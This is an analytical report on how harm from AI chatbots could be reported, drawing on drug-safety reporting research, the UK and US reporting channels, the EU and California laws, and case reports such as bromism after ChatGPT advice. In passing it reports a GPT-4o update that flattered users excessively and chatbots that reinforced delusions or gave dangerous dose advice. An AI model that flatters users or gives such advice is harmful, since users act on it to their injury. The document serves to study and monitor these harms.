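Training can increase reporting a great deal, at least for a while. The best-known evidence is *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006), a trial covering every national health service doctor in northern Portugal. The researchers randomised whole areas instead of individual doctors, which made trained doctors less likely to pass the lessons on to colleagues in the comparison group. They assigned 1,388 doctors in four areas to one-hour educational visits and 5,063 doctors in eleven areas to no visits. They based the visits on an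 earlier study that had identified what the doctors needed to learn.

Before the visits, doctors in the training areas filed 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year. At that rate, the average doctor would file one report about every 130 years. The visits added about 90 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, roughly a tenfold increase (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5). Reports did not increase significantly in the comparison group. The difference was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for twelve months.

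Reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold, and reports in which the drug was a likely cause rose almost ninefold. Reports of unexpected reactions, the kind regulators most need, rose thirtyfold, but the starting number was so low that the confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 201.

Even after the visits raised reporting tenfold, an average doctor would have filed a report only about once in ten years. Northern Portugal also had a lot of room for improvement. Its drug safety centre had been receiving about 43 reports a year per million inhabitants, according to *Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting*, while the World Health Organization recommended at least 200. If every doctor attended, the visits took about 1,400 hours of doctors' time. At the average rate of increase, they produced about 125 extra reports in a year, or one for every eleven hours.

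Other campaigns have also produced large increases in reporting. Pink Sheet's *Adverse Drug Reaction Reports Increased 17-Fold* describes a Rhode Island project that taught physicians about reporting. By 1988, direct reports to the FDA were more than 17 times their 1981 to 1985 average. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a trial in which one medical centre got posters, lectures, online training and reminders, and two others got none. The odds of a report were 74 times higher at the first centre during the campaign, then gradually fell. Because only one centre got the training, local factors such as an enthusiastic head nurse could account for some of the difference.

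The average effect is smaller. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) combined five studies with 21,655 participants. A training session with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9), although the reviewers have low certainty in this result. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to hospital discharge forms roughly doubled reporting.

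Shalviri and colleagues couldn't tell whether cheaper methods (letters, emails, financial incentives or a link to the form in patients' electronic records) made any difference. This matters because a regulator or professional body that wanted reports about chatbots would be tempted to start with an email.

None of the 15 studies in the review counted false reports. A professional who reports a drug harm can at least check that the patient took the drug. A campaign that tells teachers to look out for chatbot harm could produce many reports about pupils who are unhappy for other reasons, and nobody has measured how large this problem would be.

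Another approach is to have someone else fill in the doctor's paperwork. In 2004, the Portuguese centre arranged for its own staff to visit a hospital allergy department regularly, fill in the forms for any suspected drug reactions, and have the doctor sign them. It later did the same at two more hospitals. This approach doesn't depend on anyone remembering a training session, but it needs a place where many cases turn up, as drug reactions do in allergy clinics. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent might be a psychiatric emergency service.

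### What app users would do

The closest direct evidence on digital products is about mental health apps. The MHRA commissioned the research firm Woodnewton to find out how people recognise and report harm from them. *Digital Mental Health Technology* (Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, 2025) describes 24 focus groups with 131 adults, six groups with 39 young people aged 13 to 17, and interviews with 30 professionals. Of the adults, 93 had a diagnosed mental health condition.

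Most adults said that if an app harmed them, they would delete it and do nothing more. When asked to imagine that a fitness app's bad weightlifting advice had seriously injured their back, many said they would still only stop using the app, because they would assume they had misused it or been foolish to rely on it. They are unlikely to complain about a less obvious harm, such as feeling lower than they did a month earlier.

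Participants gave several reasons for not reporting harm from a mental health app: they wouldn't know how, they expected it to make no difference, and they would find it hard while unwell. One participant didn't feel entitled to complain about anything free, which is discouraging given how many people use chatbots without paying. People who file a Yellow Card report also get no treatment or compensation for doing so, and Humphreys and colleagues compare filing one to giving blood.

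The study is not quite consistent about how much not knowing how to report stops people from reporting. It lists this among the main reasons, but elsewhere concludes that it isn't a major barrier, because people were confident they could find the right place to complain. The second account seems more convincing, since people work out how to complain about a cancelled holiday without training. If so, publicity for the Yellow Card would help less than evidence that somebody acts on the reports, because most participants doubted that the regulator could make a developer fix anything.

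Participants would, however, probably tell a professional about a harm if that professional had provided or recommended the app. This is encouraging for the idea of intermediaries, but it applied mainly to people already receiving continuing care, since few would book a GP appointment just to report a bad app. Also, most people who use ChatGPT chose it themselves. Some participants thought they might also tell a professional they saw regularly about a problem with an app they had found themselves, but they were less committed to doing so.

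The teenagers said harm would have to be very significant before they would think of reporting it. They said they would then most likely tell a teacher or another trusted adult, and were extremely unlikely to use a separate website. This supports including teachers in a reporting system, though perhaps less than it appears, because schools recruited four of the six groups and hosted the discussions, and few of the teenagers had used an app for their mental health. In the American survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, most of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

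### What the professionals would do

The 30 professionals included ten social workers, three GPs, three mental health nurses, three school safeguarding staff and a psychiatrist. Most knew little about the risks of these apps and had encountered few or no cases where an app appeared to cause harm. One GP said, "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems."

Users and healthcare professionals were each relying on the other to notice harm from an app. Users thought they would find such harm very hard to notice in themselves, and were much more confident that a professional would spot it. Professionals expected that anyone harmed by an app would stop using it.

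When professionals did see harm, they dealt with the individual case. A psychological wellbeing practitioner described a young client who was using an app to count her days without self-harm. The practitioner knew that the app also had chat rooms where people posted images of self-harm, and suggested that the client delete the app.

Most professionals would take a concern about an app to a colleague or manager, and many thought it would be enough to limit or stop its use in their own organisation. One practitioner felt a moral duty to do more, but doubted she would find time to email the company. Concerns about children were simpler to handle because child protection gives staff a clear procedure, but reports made that way don't necessarily reach the developer.

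Most of the healthcare professionals knew about the Yellow Card scheme, and some had used it. Most of the other interviewees had never heard of it. No one in either group connected it with mental health apps until the interviewer brought it up, and one GP then decided that it made sense. This lack of awareness should be fairly easy to correct, at least among doctors and nurses who already report drug reactions. A social worker would have to learn both what an adverse event is and where to report one.

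The study has limits as evidence about chatbots. It is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate what percentage of people would report harm, and it relies on what people think they would do. It included no pharmacists or librarians. It was also mostly about apps that participants considered low in both risk and benefit, although ChatGPT came up several times. The psychiatrist had met children who used it to create a friend, and one adult's friend had told it to act as her therapist.

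People might be quicker to suspect a chatbot than a meditation app, since participants were already wary of AI. But some worried that an AI product could strengthen a user's negative beliefs without the user noticing. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend is also unlikely to delete it as casually as these participants deleted apps.

### No reports about AI scribes

Errors by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, should be easier to report, because the clinician using one knows what the patient said, can compare it with the draft, and knows the product's name. In 2025, the MHRA urged GPs to report errors by AI tools through the Yellow Card scheme. It also searched its database for adverse incidents involving scribes and found none, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*.

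The scribes had probably made some mistakes. The chair of the Royal College of GPs told the magazine that the college knew scribes could produce inaccurate or invented details. GPs may have caught the errors before any harmed a patient. But the MHRA counts events that almost caused an injury as adverse incidents, and it also asked for reports of suspected inaccuracies.

A GP's comment below the article suggests one explanation. He didn't use a scribe, but assumed that its notes were a first draft for the doctor to check. He wouldn't report himself for a mistake that he corrected in his own draft, and saw no reason to treat the software differently. That is sensible for one set of notes, but if 500 doctors each correct the same invented allergy without reporting it, the manufacturer won't learn about the fault, and another doctor in a hurry may miss it.

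More recent evidence from the UK also suggests that few people report. The MHRA (2026) summarised 761 responses to a call for evidence by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA on new rules. Healthcare professionals worried that safety incidents in general are under-reported, and blamed much of this on workload. Some didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme covers medical devices, including those that use AI. One asked for a similar central system to collect AI errors such as hallucinations and misdiagnoses, although the Yellow Card scheme already accepts such reports when the product is a medical device. The summary can't show how widespread under-reporting is, because respondents chose to take part and it doesn't count how many made each point.

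### From 1,000 harmed users to four reports

An invented example shows how quickly the losses add up. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people. Of these, 40% see a professional afterwards, and 30% of those mention the chatbot. The professionals recognise the harm in half of these cases and report 6% of the cases they recognise:

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.06 = 3.6

That is about four reports.

The percentages are guesses, but two have some basis. In the KFF poll, 42% of people who got mental health information from AI followed up with a professional, and the 6% is what remains after Hazell and Shakir's 94% underreporting rate. The 30% may be too low, since about half of American patients who use AI for health seem to tell their doctor. Using 50% instead gives six reports.

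The 6% may also be too low. Hazell and Shakir's figure already includes some reactions that nobody recognised, so the example counts part of that loss twice. Without the separate step for recognition, there would be about seven reports. But teachers and librarians aren't used to reporting products, so even 6% could be too high for them.

The next table shows what would happen if one step worked perfectly and the others stayed the same.

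| Change | Reports per 1,000 harmed users |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 4 |
| Professionals recognise every case they hear about | 7 |
| Every harmed user sees a professional | 9 |
| Everyone who sees a professional mentions the chatbot | 12 |
| Professionals report every case they recognise | 60 |

Reporting has by far the most room for improvement, but even if professionals reported every case they recognised, 940 of the 1,000 harmed users would still go unreported. Training people to file reports can't recover those cases. Finding them would require asking patients about chatbots or reaching people who see no professional.

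A tenfold rise in reporting, as in Portugal, would produce 36 reports, but professionals would have to report 60% of the cases they recognised, which is a lot to expect. The threefold rise that Shalviri and colleagues found would produce about 11 reports.

### What ten times as many reports would change

More reports make it easier to tell a real pattern from chance. In the earlier example of a chatbot register, 30 of the 1,000 reports on product A were of delusions, compared with 50 of the 5,000 on all other chatbots. If professionals had sent only a tenth as many reports, the counts would be 3 of 100 and 5 of 500. The proportional reporting ratio would still be 3, and product A would still meet the three-case minimum for a signal. But chi-squared would fall from about 25 to about 2.5, below the threshold of 4, so an analyst who followed the usual rules would not investigate product A.

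However, having more reports doesn't make them representative. Suppose that of the 1,000 harmed users, 500 got wrong advice about a drug dose and 500 became dependent on the chatbot for company. People with a dosing problem are more likely to see a professional and to mention where the advice came from, and the professional is more likely to recognise the harm. The next table splits the original example into these two groups, keeping the same totals.

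| Step | All harmed users | Wrong dose advice | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmed | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| See a professional | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Mention the chatbot | 120 | 105 | 15 |
| Professional recognises the harm | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Professional reports it (6%) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Reports after a tenfold rise (60%) | 36 | 34 | 2 |

The two harms are equally common, but there are 19 reports of bad dose advice for every report of dependence, and the tenfold rise doesn't change that ratio. A developer that set its priorities by counting these reports would put nearly all its effort into fixing dose advice.

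The reports would also under-represent some groups. People without a doctor would seldom appear in them. Participants in the Woodnewton study associated social class and discrimination with feeling not entitled to complain, so poorer users may report less even when they suffer the same harm.

Training can further distort the reporting data, because it raises some kinds of reports more than others. In Portugal, reports of unexpected reactions rose about five times as much as reports of serious ones, though both estimates are imprecise. The effect also fades. If a regulator trained every pharmacist in a city in March, the city's reports about chatbots would probably jump in April and decline over the following year, even if the chatbots hadn't changed. A developer that released a new model in June could easily take credit for the decline.

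## What a report of chatbot harm must contain and where it can go

A pharmacist reporting a bad reaction to lamotrigine names the drug, the dose and what happened to the patient. A report about a chatbot needs more detail. An analyst can learn much less from "ChatGPT, bad advice, seizure" because the name "ChatGPT" doesn't identify what the patient was exposed to. The pharmacist also needs somewhere to send the report.

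### Where chatbots differ from drugs

A chatbot's behaviour can change overnight while its name stays the same, whereas a lamotrigine tablet has the same active ingredient whenever it is sold. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. It began withdrawing the update within days, and the model kept the same name throughout. Developers announce their big releases, but they can also adjust the model's standing instructions, its safety filters or the rule that decides which model answers a question, and most users won't notice.

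Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, chaired the technology working group of the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. He thinks regulators can't rely on a single approval for generative AI because it "can behave differently in different circumstances" and can evolve after its release (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). Batches of vaccines and other biological medicines can also vary, though less, so drug regulators ask for the batch number in reports of harm. For a chatbot, the date and time can serve the same purpose if the developer keeps records of what it was running.

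Answers also differ from one person to the next because they are partly random and may draw on earlier messages, saved memories and the user's custom instructions (standing requests about how to reply). A developer who types the reported question into a fresh account may therefore get a safe answer. If a model gives a dangerous reply one time in 50, a tester who asks the question ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

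Asking the chatbot the same question 150 times takes little effort and hurts nobody, whereas restarting a suspect drug can harm the patient. Repeating the question can confirm that the chatbot gives bad advice, but not that the advice harmed the person in the report.

Chatbot use also has no equivalent of a drug dose. Bowen Wan and ChatGPT exchanged roughly 250 messages a day over three years, but it isn't clear what would count as a high or low dose. One wrong reply about a drug interaction can put someone in hospital, while dependence may develop over months of harmless replies. A rough note of how often and for how long the person has used the chatbot is probably the best available substitute.

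Outsiders also can't count the people exposed. German researchers could divide reports of drug reactions by the number of patients with prescriptions. OpenAI publishes its total number of weekly users, but outsiders can't work out from that how many people asked a particular model about stopping an anti-seizure drug. Without that count, they can't rule out that a chatbot with more reports about tapering advice simply had more conversations about tapering. Developers could supply a rough count by using software to sort conversations by subject.

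Chatbot harm is in one respect much easier to investigate than drug harm, because the user's account may hold the full conversation, while a tablet leaves no comparable record of what it did in the body. A pharmacist can read a chatbot's schedule for tapering a drug and judge from pharmacology alone whether it was dangerous, without having to establish what caused the patient's seizure.

A transcript doesn't show whether the user followed the advice. A screenshot can mislead if it leaves out an earlier message saying the question was for a novel. Transcripts can also be lost when users delete conversations or use temporary chats, which never appear in their history.

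### One report, filled in

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, mentions two long nosebleeds while collecting his tablets. The pharmacist asks whether he has taken anything new. He says a chatbot told him ibuprofen would be fine for his back, and he shows her the reply on his phone. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. The table shows the report she makes with his permission and how easily someone in her position could usually fill in each field.

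| Field | Her entry | Can she usually supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Product A, phone app | Yes, if the customer names it |
| Model version | Not shown on the screen | Rarely |
| Date and time | 3 November 2026, in the evening | The date, often; the exact time, rarely |
| Account type | Free adult account, he thinks | Only if she asks |
| Memory or custom instructions | Memory switched on; he mentioned warfarin in a conversation in August, but doesn't know whether the app saved it | Rarely |
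| The exchange | He asked whether ibuprofen was safe for back pain. The reply gave a dose, advised taking it with food, and didn't ask about other medicines. Photo of one screen attached | In part, if he shows her |
| Amount of use | Most days for about a year, mainly for recipes and health questions | Roughly |
| The user's condition | Irregular heartbeat; warfarin for six years | Medicines, yes; diagnosis, sometimes |
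| What the user did | Took 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day for five days | Only from his account |
| Outcome | Nosebleeds of over half an hour on days four and five; stopped ibuprofen; none in the ten days since | In part |
| Other causes considered | Finished a course of clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect, in the same week; no recent blood test | In part; his doctor may know more |

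Because of the antibiotic, an assessor would probably rate the link between the ibuprofen and the nosebleeds as no more than "possible". The report is still valuable because a chatbot that recommends ibuprofen without asking about other medicines is faulty whether or not it caused these nosebleeds.

The memory field matters because a developer would fix the two possible faults differently. If the app had saved the fact that he took warfarin, the model recommended ibuprofen even though it had that information. If the app hadn't saved it, the model's fault was not asking about his medicines. The pharmacist can't tell which fault she has found.

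Most of the information the pharmacist can't supply is on the developer's servers: the model version, the exact time, the account type, the saved memories and the full exchange. The customer can retrieve some of it. ChatGPT's downloadable archive of a user's data records the time and model for individual messages, but few customers will request an archive while in a queue. Sharing a link to the conversation is easier, but ChatGPT's shared links leave out custom instructions. It might be better to give each conversation a reference number that the customer could read out. The developer could then look up the technical details with the customer's consent, and the pharmacist could concentrate on the medical ones.

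A form that required all eleven fields would probably get very few reports, because professionals already cite lack of time as a reason for not reporting drug reactions. A chatbot register could start with the four elements that drug regulators require (a reporter, a patient, a product and an adverse event) plus the date, since without it even the developer may be unable to tell which version was involved.

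Librarians could use an even shorter form. A report of an invented book needs the title, the date and, if the patron knows it, the product, but no personal history. Dependence on a chatbot is hard to report on the form because no single exchange contains the harm. A therapist reporting it would do better to describe how the person's use and daily life changed over several months, and perhaps attach a few conversations the person is willing to share.

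### Telling the developer

The quickest way to get a complaint to the developer is through the chatbot's feedback button. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a thumbs-down button for individual replies. It links the complaint to the exchange, so the developer can identify the model that produced the reply. The man with the nosebleeds could press it at the pharmacy counter and type "I take warfarin" in the comment box.

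Normally only the account's user can press the thumbs-down button, and users who believe a bad answer have no reason to. The developer also learns little from a press about what happened afterwards. The user may have pressed it because the reply caused a nosebleed or because it was too long.

Developers also run web forms and support addresses that people, such as pharmacists, can use without having the conversation in front of them. The forms mainly suit reports of rule-breaking content and account problems, and they usually have no place to list a patient's other medicines. A pharmacist who writes in may get an acknowledgement but shouldn't expect to learn what the company concluded. Other people won't learn it either because, as Reiter complains, vendors keep feedback to themselves as commercial information.

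Teachers in England have a somewhat better route for reporting harm when the school supplied the chatbot, because the Department for Education expects suppliers to have a complaints mechanism. This doesn't help when a pupil chose the chatbot herself.

### The Yellow Card and the Commission's recommendations

Both the public and professionals can report through the Yellow Card scheme, and their reports go to a regulator, the MHRA. In January 2026, the MHRA published guidance for people who use or recommend mental health apps, and named teachers among its intended readers. The guidance advises them to file a Yellow Card if a regulated tool causes harm or distress. (Healthcare professionals in Scotland report device problems to a separate body, the Incident Reporting and Investigation Centre.) The MHRA has also edited the Yellow Card website to make it clearer that the scheme accepts these reports.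 In June, the MHRA (2026) asked its newsletter readers to share the guidance with their networks.

So a teacher has an official invitation to report, but only about some products. Under the guidance, an app counts as a medical device if, for example, its maker claims it diagnoses, treats or manages a mental health condition. Such an app should carry a CE or UKCA safety mark, and anyone can check whether it is on the MHRA's public register. Other apps are "wellbeing or lifestyle products", which may not have gone through the same checks.

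Whether a tool is a regulated medical device depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes recent MHRA guidance under which a tool is not a regulated device if it only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. Some of the AI scribes whose errors the MHRA urged GPs to report in 2025 presumably fall into that group. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the rules too, because their developers don't present them as medical products. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

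The pharmacist with the warfarin case could get round this by filing a Yellow Card about the ibuprofen and mentioning the chatbot in her description. The scheme accepts suspected reactions to medicines bought without a prescription, including interactions. It would record the report under ibuprofen and warfarin, so an analyst would find the mention of the chatbot only by reading or searching the free text. It would still be worth the MHRA searching the descriptions it already holds for the names of the main chatbots, since this would take very little work and might turn up cases that nobody has thought of as AI incidents.

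The Yellow Card scheme may soon improve. The National Commission (2026) published its final recommendations on 10 September, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to HTN, they include improving the scheme, developing information sharing, and having manufacturers report more regularly on how their AI devices perform. Manufacturers would also get a process for reporting new risks and declining performance, and could be fined for breaking the law. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's earlier findings, says a centralised reporting system had wide support.

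The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. The MHRA compares this to its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which summarise Yellow Card reports for each medicine. This could be the most useful change for people who report. Many participants in the Woodnewton study of mental health apps doubted that a report would achieve anything. A public record would at least show them that their report had arrived and whether others had noticed the same fault.

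The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and set out initial next steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the changes could make it easier for healthcare professionals to give feedback and report, and could give the public better opportunities to raise concerns. The same day, the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on monitoring products after they go on sale.

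HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has also called for "easy routes to raise concerns" for patients and professionals in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). But making it easier to report concerns doesn't widen the range of products that the MHRA regulates, and the Commission was mainly concerned with AI in healthcare. For consumer chatbots, the Commission's most important recommendation may be to update the definition of a medical device so that it is clearer when the law covers software and AI. The wording could determine whether the MHRA regulates a chatbot that answers millions of questions about medicines.

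### Reporting in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar boundary. Anyone can send it a voluntary report about a medical device through its MedWatch programme. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, generally within 30 days, and hospitals and nursing homes have their own reporting duties. The regulations explicitly exclude school nurses' offices from these facility duties. The FDA acknowledges a consumer's report but follows up only if it needs more information.

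A MedWatch report about a general-purpose chatbot would face the same problem as a Yellow Card. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease, and it has no approved product called ChatGPT to attach the report to. An American pharmacist, like a British one, could report the drug and describe the chatbot's role.

ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, offers more to the person who reports. Since 1972 it has run the Problem Reporting Network, a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical technology, and in August 2026 it added an explicit pathway for AI. Clinicians, healthcare providers and health systems across the United States can use it to report suspected errors, wrong outputs or unsafe behaviour, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate every submission and tell the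 submitter what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

The other official channels don't offer that reply, and it may do more than publicity to encourage a second report. It is less clear whether ECRI wants reports about customers who used a chatbot at home. The announcement mentions "personal chatbots" when describing the spread of AI, but the new pathway covers AI encountered "in clinical or operational use". A pharmacist could reasonably submit the warfarin case, because the chatbot's advice interfered with treatment she was helping to manage. A teacher or librarian would be well outside the group that ECRI invites to report. ECRI also can't require a developer to change anything or to respond.

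Americans can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission, which takes reports from anyone about almost any kind of business. It uses them to look for fraud and unfair practices but doesn't resolve individual complaints. A parent who thinks a companion app deceived her son might have a suitable complaint, but a pharmacist reporting a drug interaction would probably find the form confusing.

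### Public collections

Some public collections cover AI harm whether or not a medical device was involved. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone about harm involving any kind of AI, and its editors decide what to publish. It mostly indexes accounts that are already public, such as news stories, so it is more useful to a librarian who has read in a newspaper about an AI-generated reading list than to a pharmacist whose case is recorded only in her notes.

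The Human Line Project collects stories of harm from chatbots, from people who send them in and from the media. Families can report what they saw, which is important when the user doesn't believe anything is wrong. It is also a support group, so a relative who writes in may hear from people who have been through something similar. Professionals may find it harder to contribute because they don't have the right to publish a patient's story.

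Reiter considers the AI Incident Database much larger but less carefully edited than the Human Line Project's collection, and notes that most people have never heard of either. He thinks case reports in medical journals are probably more accurate than both. A doctor who writes one can describe the illness, the treatment and other possible causes in detail. But the report may take months to appear, and pharmacists and teachers seldom write them.

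Publicity gives these collections some influence, and researchers can use them to see what kinds of harm are possible. None of them can make a developer reveal which model was running or how many other users got the same advice.

### What the law makes companies report

A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the regulator, so a pharmacist can start an official process by writing to the company. Recent AI laws impose a few similar reporting duties, but mostly for other kinds of harm.

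The EU AI Act defines a serious incident to include a death or serious harm to someone's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. Under Article 73, the provider of a "high-risk" system must report such an incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if somebody died. High-risk systems include software that grades students or decides college admissions, but general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk by default. A school that uses high-risk software must tell the provider about a serious incident, so a teacher can raise one through her employer. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules for education and other listed uses until December 2027.

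Article 55 of the Act is more relevant to ChatGPT and its rivals. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Under a code of practice that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, developers have 10 days to report a death after learning that their model was involved. They should also make it easier for users and other outsiders to send them information about incidents.

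In principle, a pharmacist in Lyon who wrote to OpenAI about a death could start a 10-day reporting deadline. Of these laws, this comes closest to drug safety reporting. But the developer decides whether its model was involved, and the pharmacist has no right to know whether the developer reported the death to the AI Office. The Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority that a company has broken the rules, though a chatbot can harm someone even when its developer has followed them.

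California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. These reports will not include accounts of individual cases, and the law gives a therapist who knows that a chatbot discouraged a patient from calling a crisis line no way to report it. Users who are injured because an operator violated the law can sue.

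SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a mechanism through which both developers and members of the public can report incidents. A report needs little more than the date, a plain description of the incident and the reason it qualifies. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

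A teacher or pharmacist could easily fill in that form, except for the reason the incident qualifies. The law covers "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave 200 people the same bad advice about warfarin in separate conversations would probably not qualify.

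The UK has no comparable duty for general-purpose chatbots. A developer that received the pharmacist's letter there could file it and tell nobody.

### Who can report what

The table sets out the main channels as they stood in late 2026.

| Channel | Who may report | Products covered | Who reads it | Does the reporter hear back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot's feedback button | Normally only the user | That chatbot | The developer | Rarely |
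| Developer's forms and support address | Anyone | The developer's own products | The developer | Perhaps an acknowledgement |
| Yellow Card (UK) | Anyone; Scottish health professionals report devices elsewhere | Medicines and medical devices, including regulated software | MHRA | Acknowledgement; sometimes questions |
| FDA MedWatch (US) | Anyone | Medicines and medical devices, including regulated software | FDA | Acknowledgement; sometimes questions |
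| ECRI network (US) | Clinicians and healthcare organisations | AI used in patient care | ECRI's clinical and engineering experts | Yes, with the findings |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Anyone | Almost any business | Investigators looking for fraud or unfair practices | Not with a resolution |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Any AI system | Its editors, then the public | The entry appears online if accepted |
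| Human Line Project | Users and families, mainly | Chatbots | The project, then the public if it publishes the story | Possible contact with a support group |
| California's SB 53 mechanism | Developers and the public | Frontier models, for critical safety incidents only | Office of Emergency Services | The law promises no individual reply |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone | AI systems whose provider may have broken the Act | National authority | Depends on the authority |

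No official body collects ordinary safety reports about general-purpose chatbots, compares them across products and has the power to question the developer. The British pharmacist could ask her customer to press the thumbs-down button, and then file a Yellow Card about the ibuprofen. The developer would receive the conversation but few of the medical facts. Those would go to the MHRA in a report filed under ibuprofen, and nobody would be able to connect the two reports.

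Teachers and librarians have even fewer places to send a report. A teacher can use the Yellow Card for a registered mental health app and the supplier's complaints procedure for the school's own chatbot. If a pupil has come to depend on ChatGPT at home, the teacher can only write to OpenAI or submit the case to a public collection. Librarians have no professional channel. A librarian who has kept a list of forty books invented by a chatbot can send it to the company responsible, but only if a patron can tell her which company that was.

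## What the reports collected so far show

Doctors, drug safety centres, a support group and journalists have together collected a few hundred cases of harm linked to chatbots, even without an official reporting channel. Some cases are convincing, and together they give a fair idea of what can go wrong. None of the collections shows how often such harm occurs, and professionals reported fewer of the cases than one might expect.

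### The man who replaced table salt

One of the best-documented cases is a poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He told staff that he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

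Nobody had reason to suspect a chatbot at that point. The first real clue was a blood test in which the man's chloride appeared to be 126 mmol/L, above the normal maximum of 108, while his sodium was normal. That combination suggested the laboratory's machine was counting something else as chloride, which happens when blood contains a lot of bromide. The doctors consulted poison control specialists, ruled out other causes and concluded that bromide was the cause. A specific test eventually found 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

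The man explained what had happened only once he was improving. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well without the antipsychotic two weeks after he left.

The doctors could detect this because bromide shows up in blood and bromide poisoning is now so rare that they had to find the source. In the early twentieth century, when many common remedies contained bromide, it may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. If a chatbot's advice had led the man to a diet that only raised his blood pressure, a doctor would probably have treated the blood pressure without learning about the chatbot.

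The evidence that bromide made him ill is about as strong as a single case can provide. The evidence for ChatGPT's role is much weaker, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They think he used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, based on the dates. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer noted that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

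This makes the man's account plausible, but only the conversation log could show how serious ChatGPT's fault was. Eichenberger and colleagues suspect that the swap he read about was meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If he asked a general chemistry question and applied the answer to his diet, ChatGPT failed to ask an obvious follow-up question. If he said he wanted to eat the substitute, the failure was far worse.

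Psychiatric cases are harder to judge because they have no equivalent of the bromide test. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. Pierre and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the cases described in the media were new psychosis and how many were an existing illness getting worse.

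Shah and Morrin conclude that the chatbot was not the primary cause of their patient's psychosis, which they call substance-induced. They see the chatbot as one of several factors that affected his behaviour and his engagement with treatment. They suggest that clinicians discuss with such patients a plan to restrict chatbot access while they are acutely ill. Any improvement that followed would be weak dechallenge evidence, since most patients would start medication at about the same time.

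### Drug reactions in France

Ordinary drug safety reporting in France has also picked up harm from chatbots. In August 2026, specialists at regional pharmacovigilance centres in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne published *When generative AI goes off the rails*, a paper on adverse drug reactions linked to generative AI (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026).

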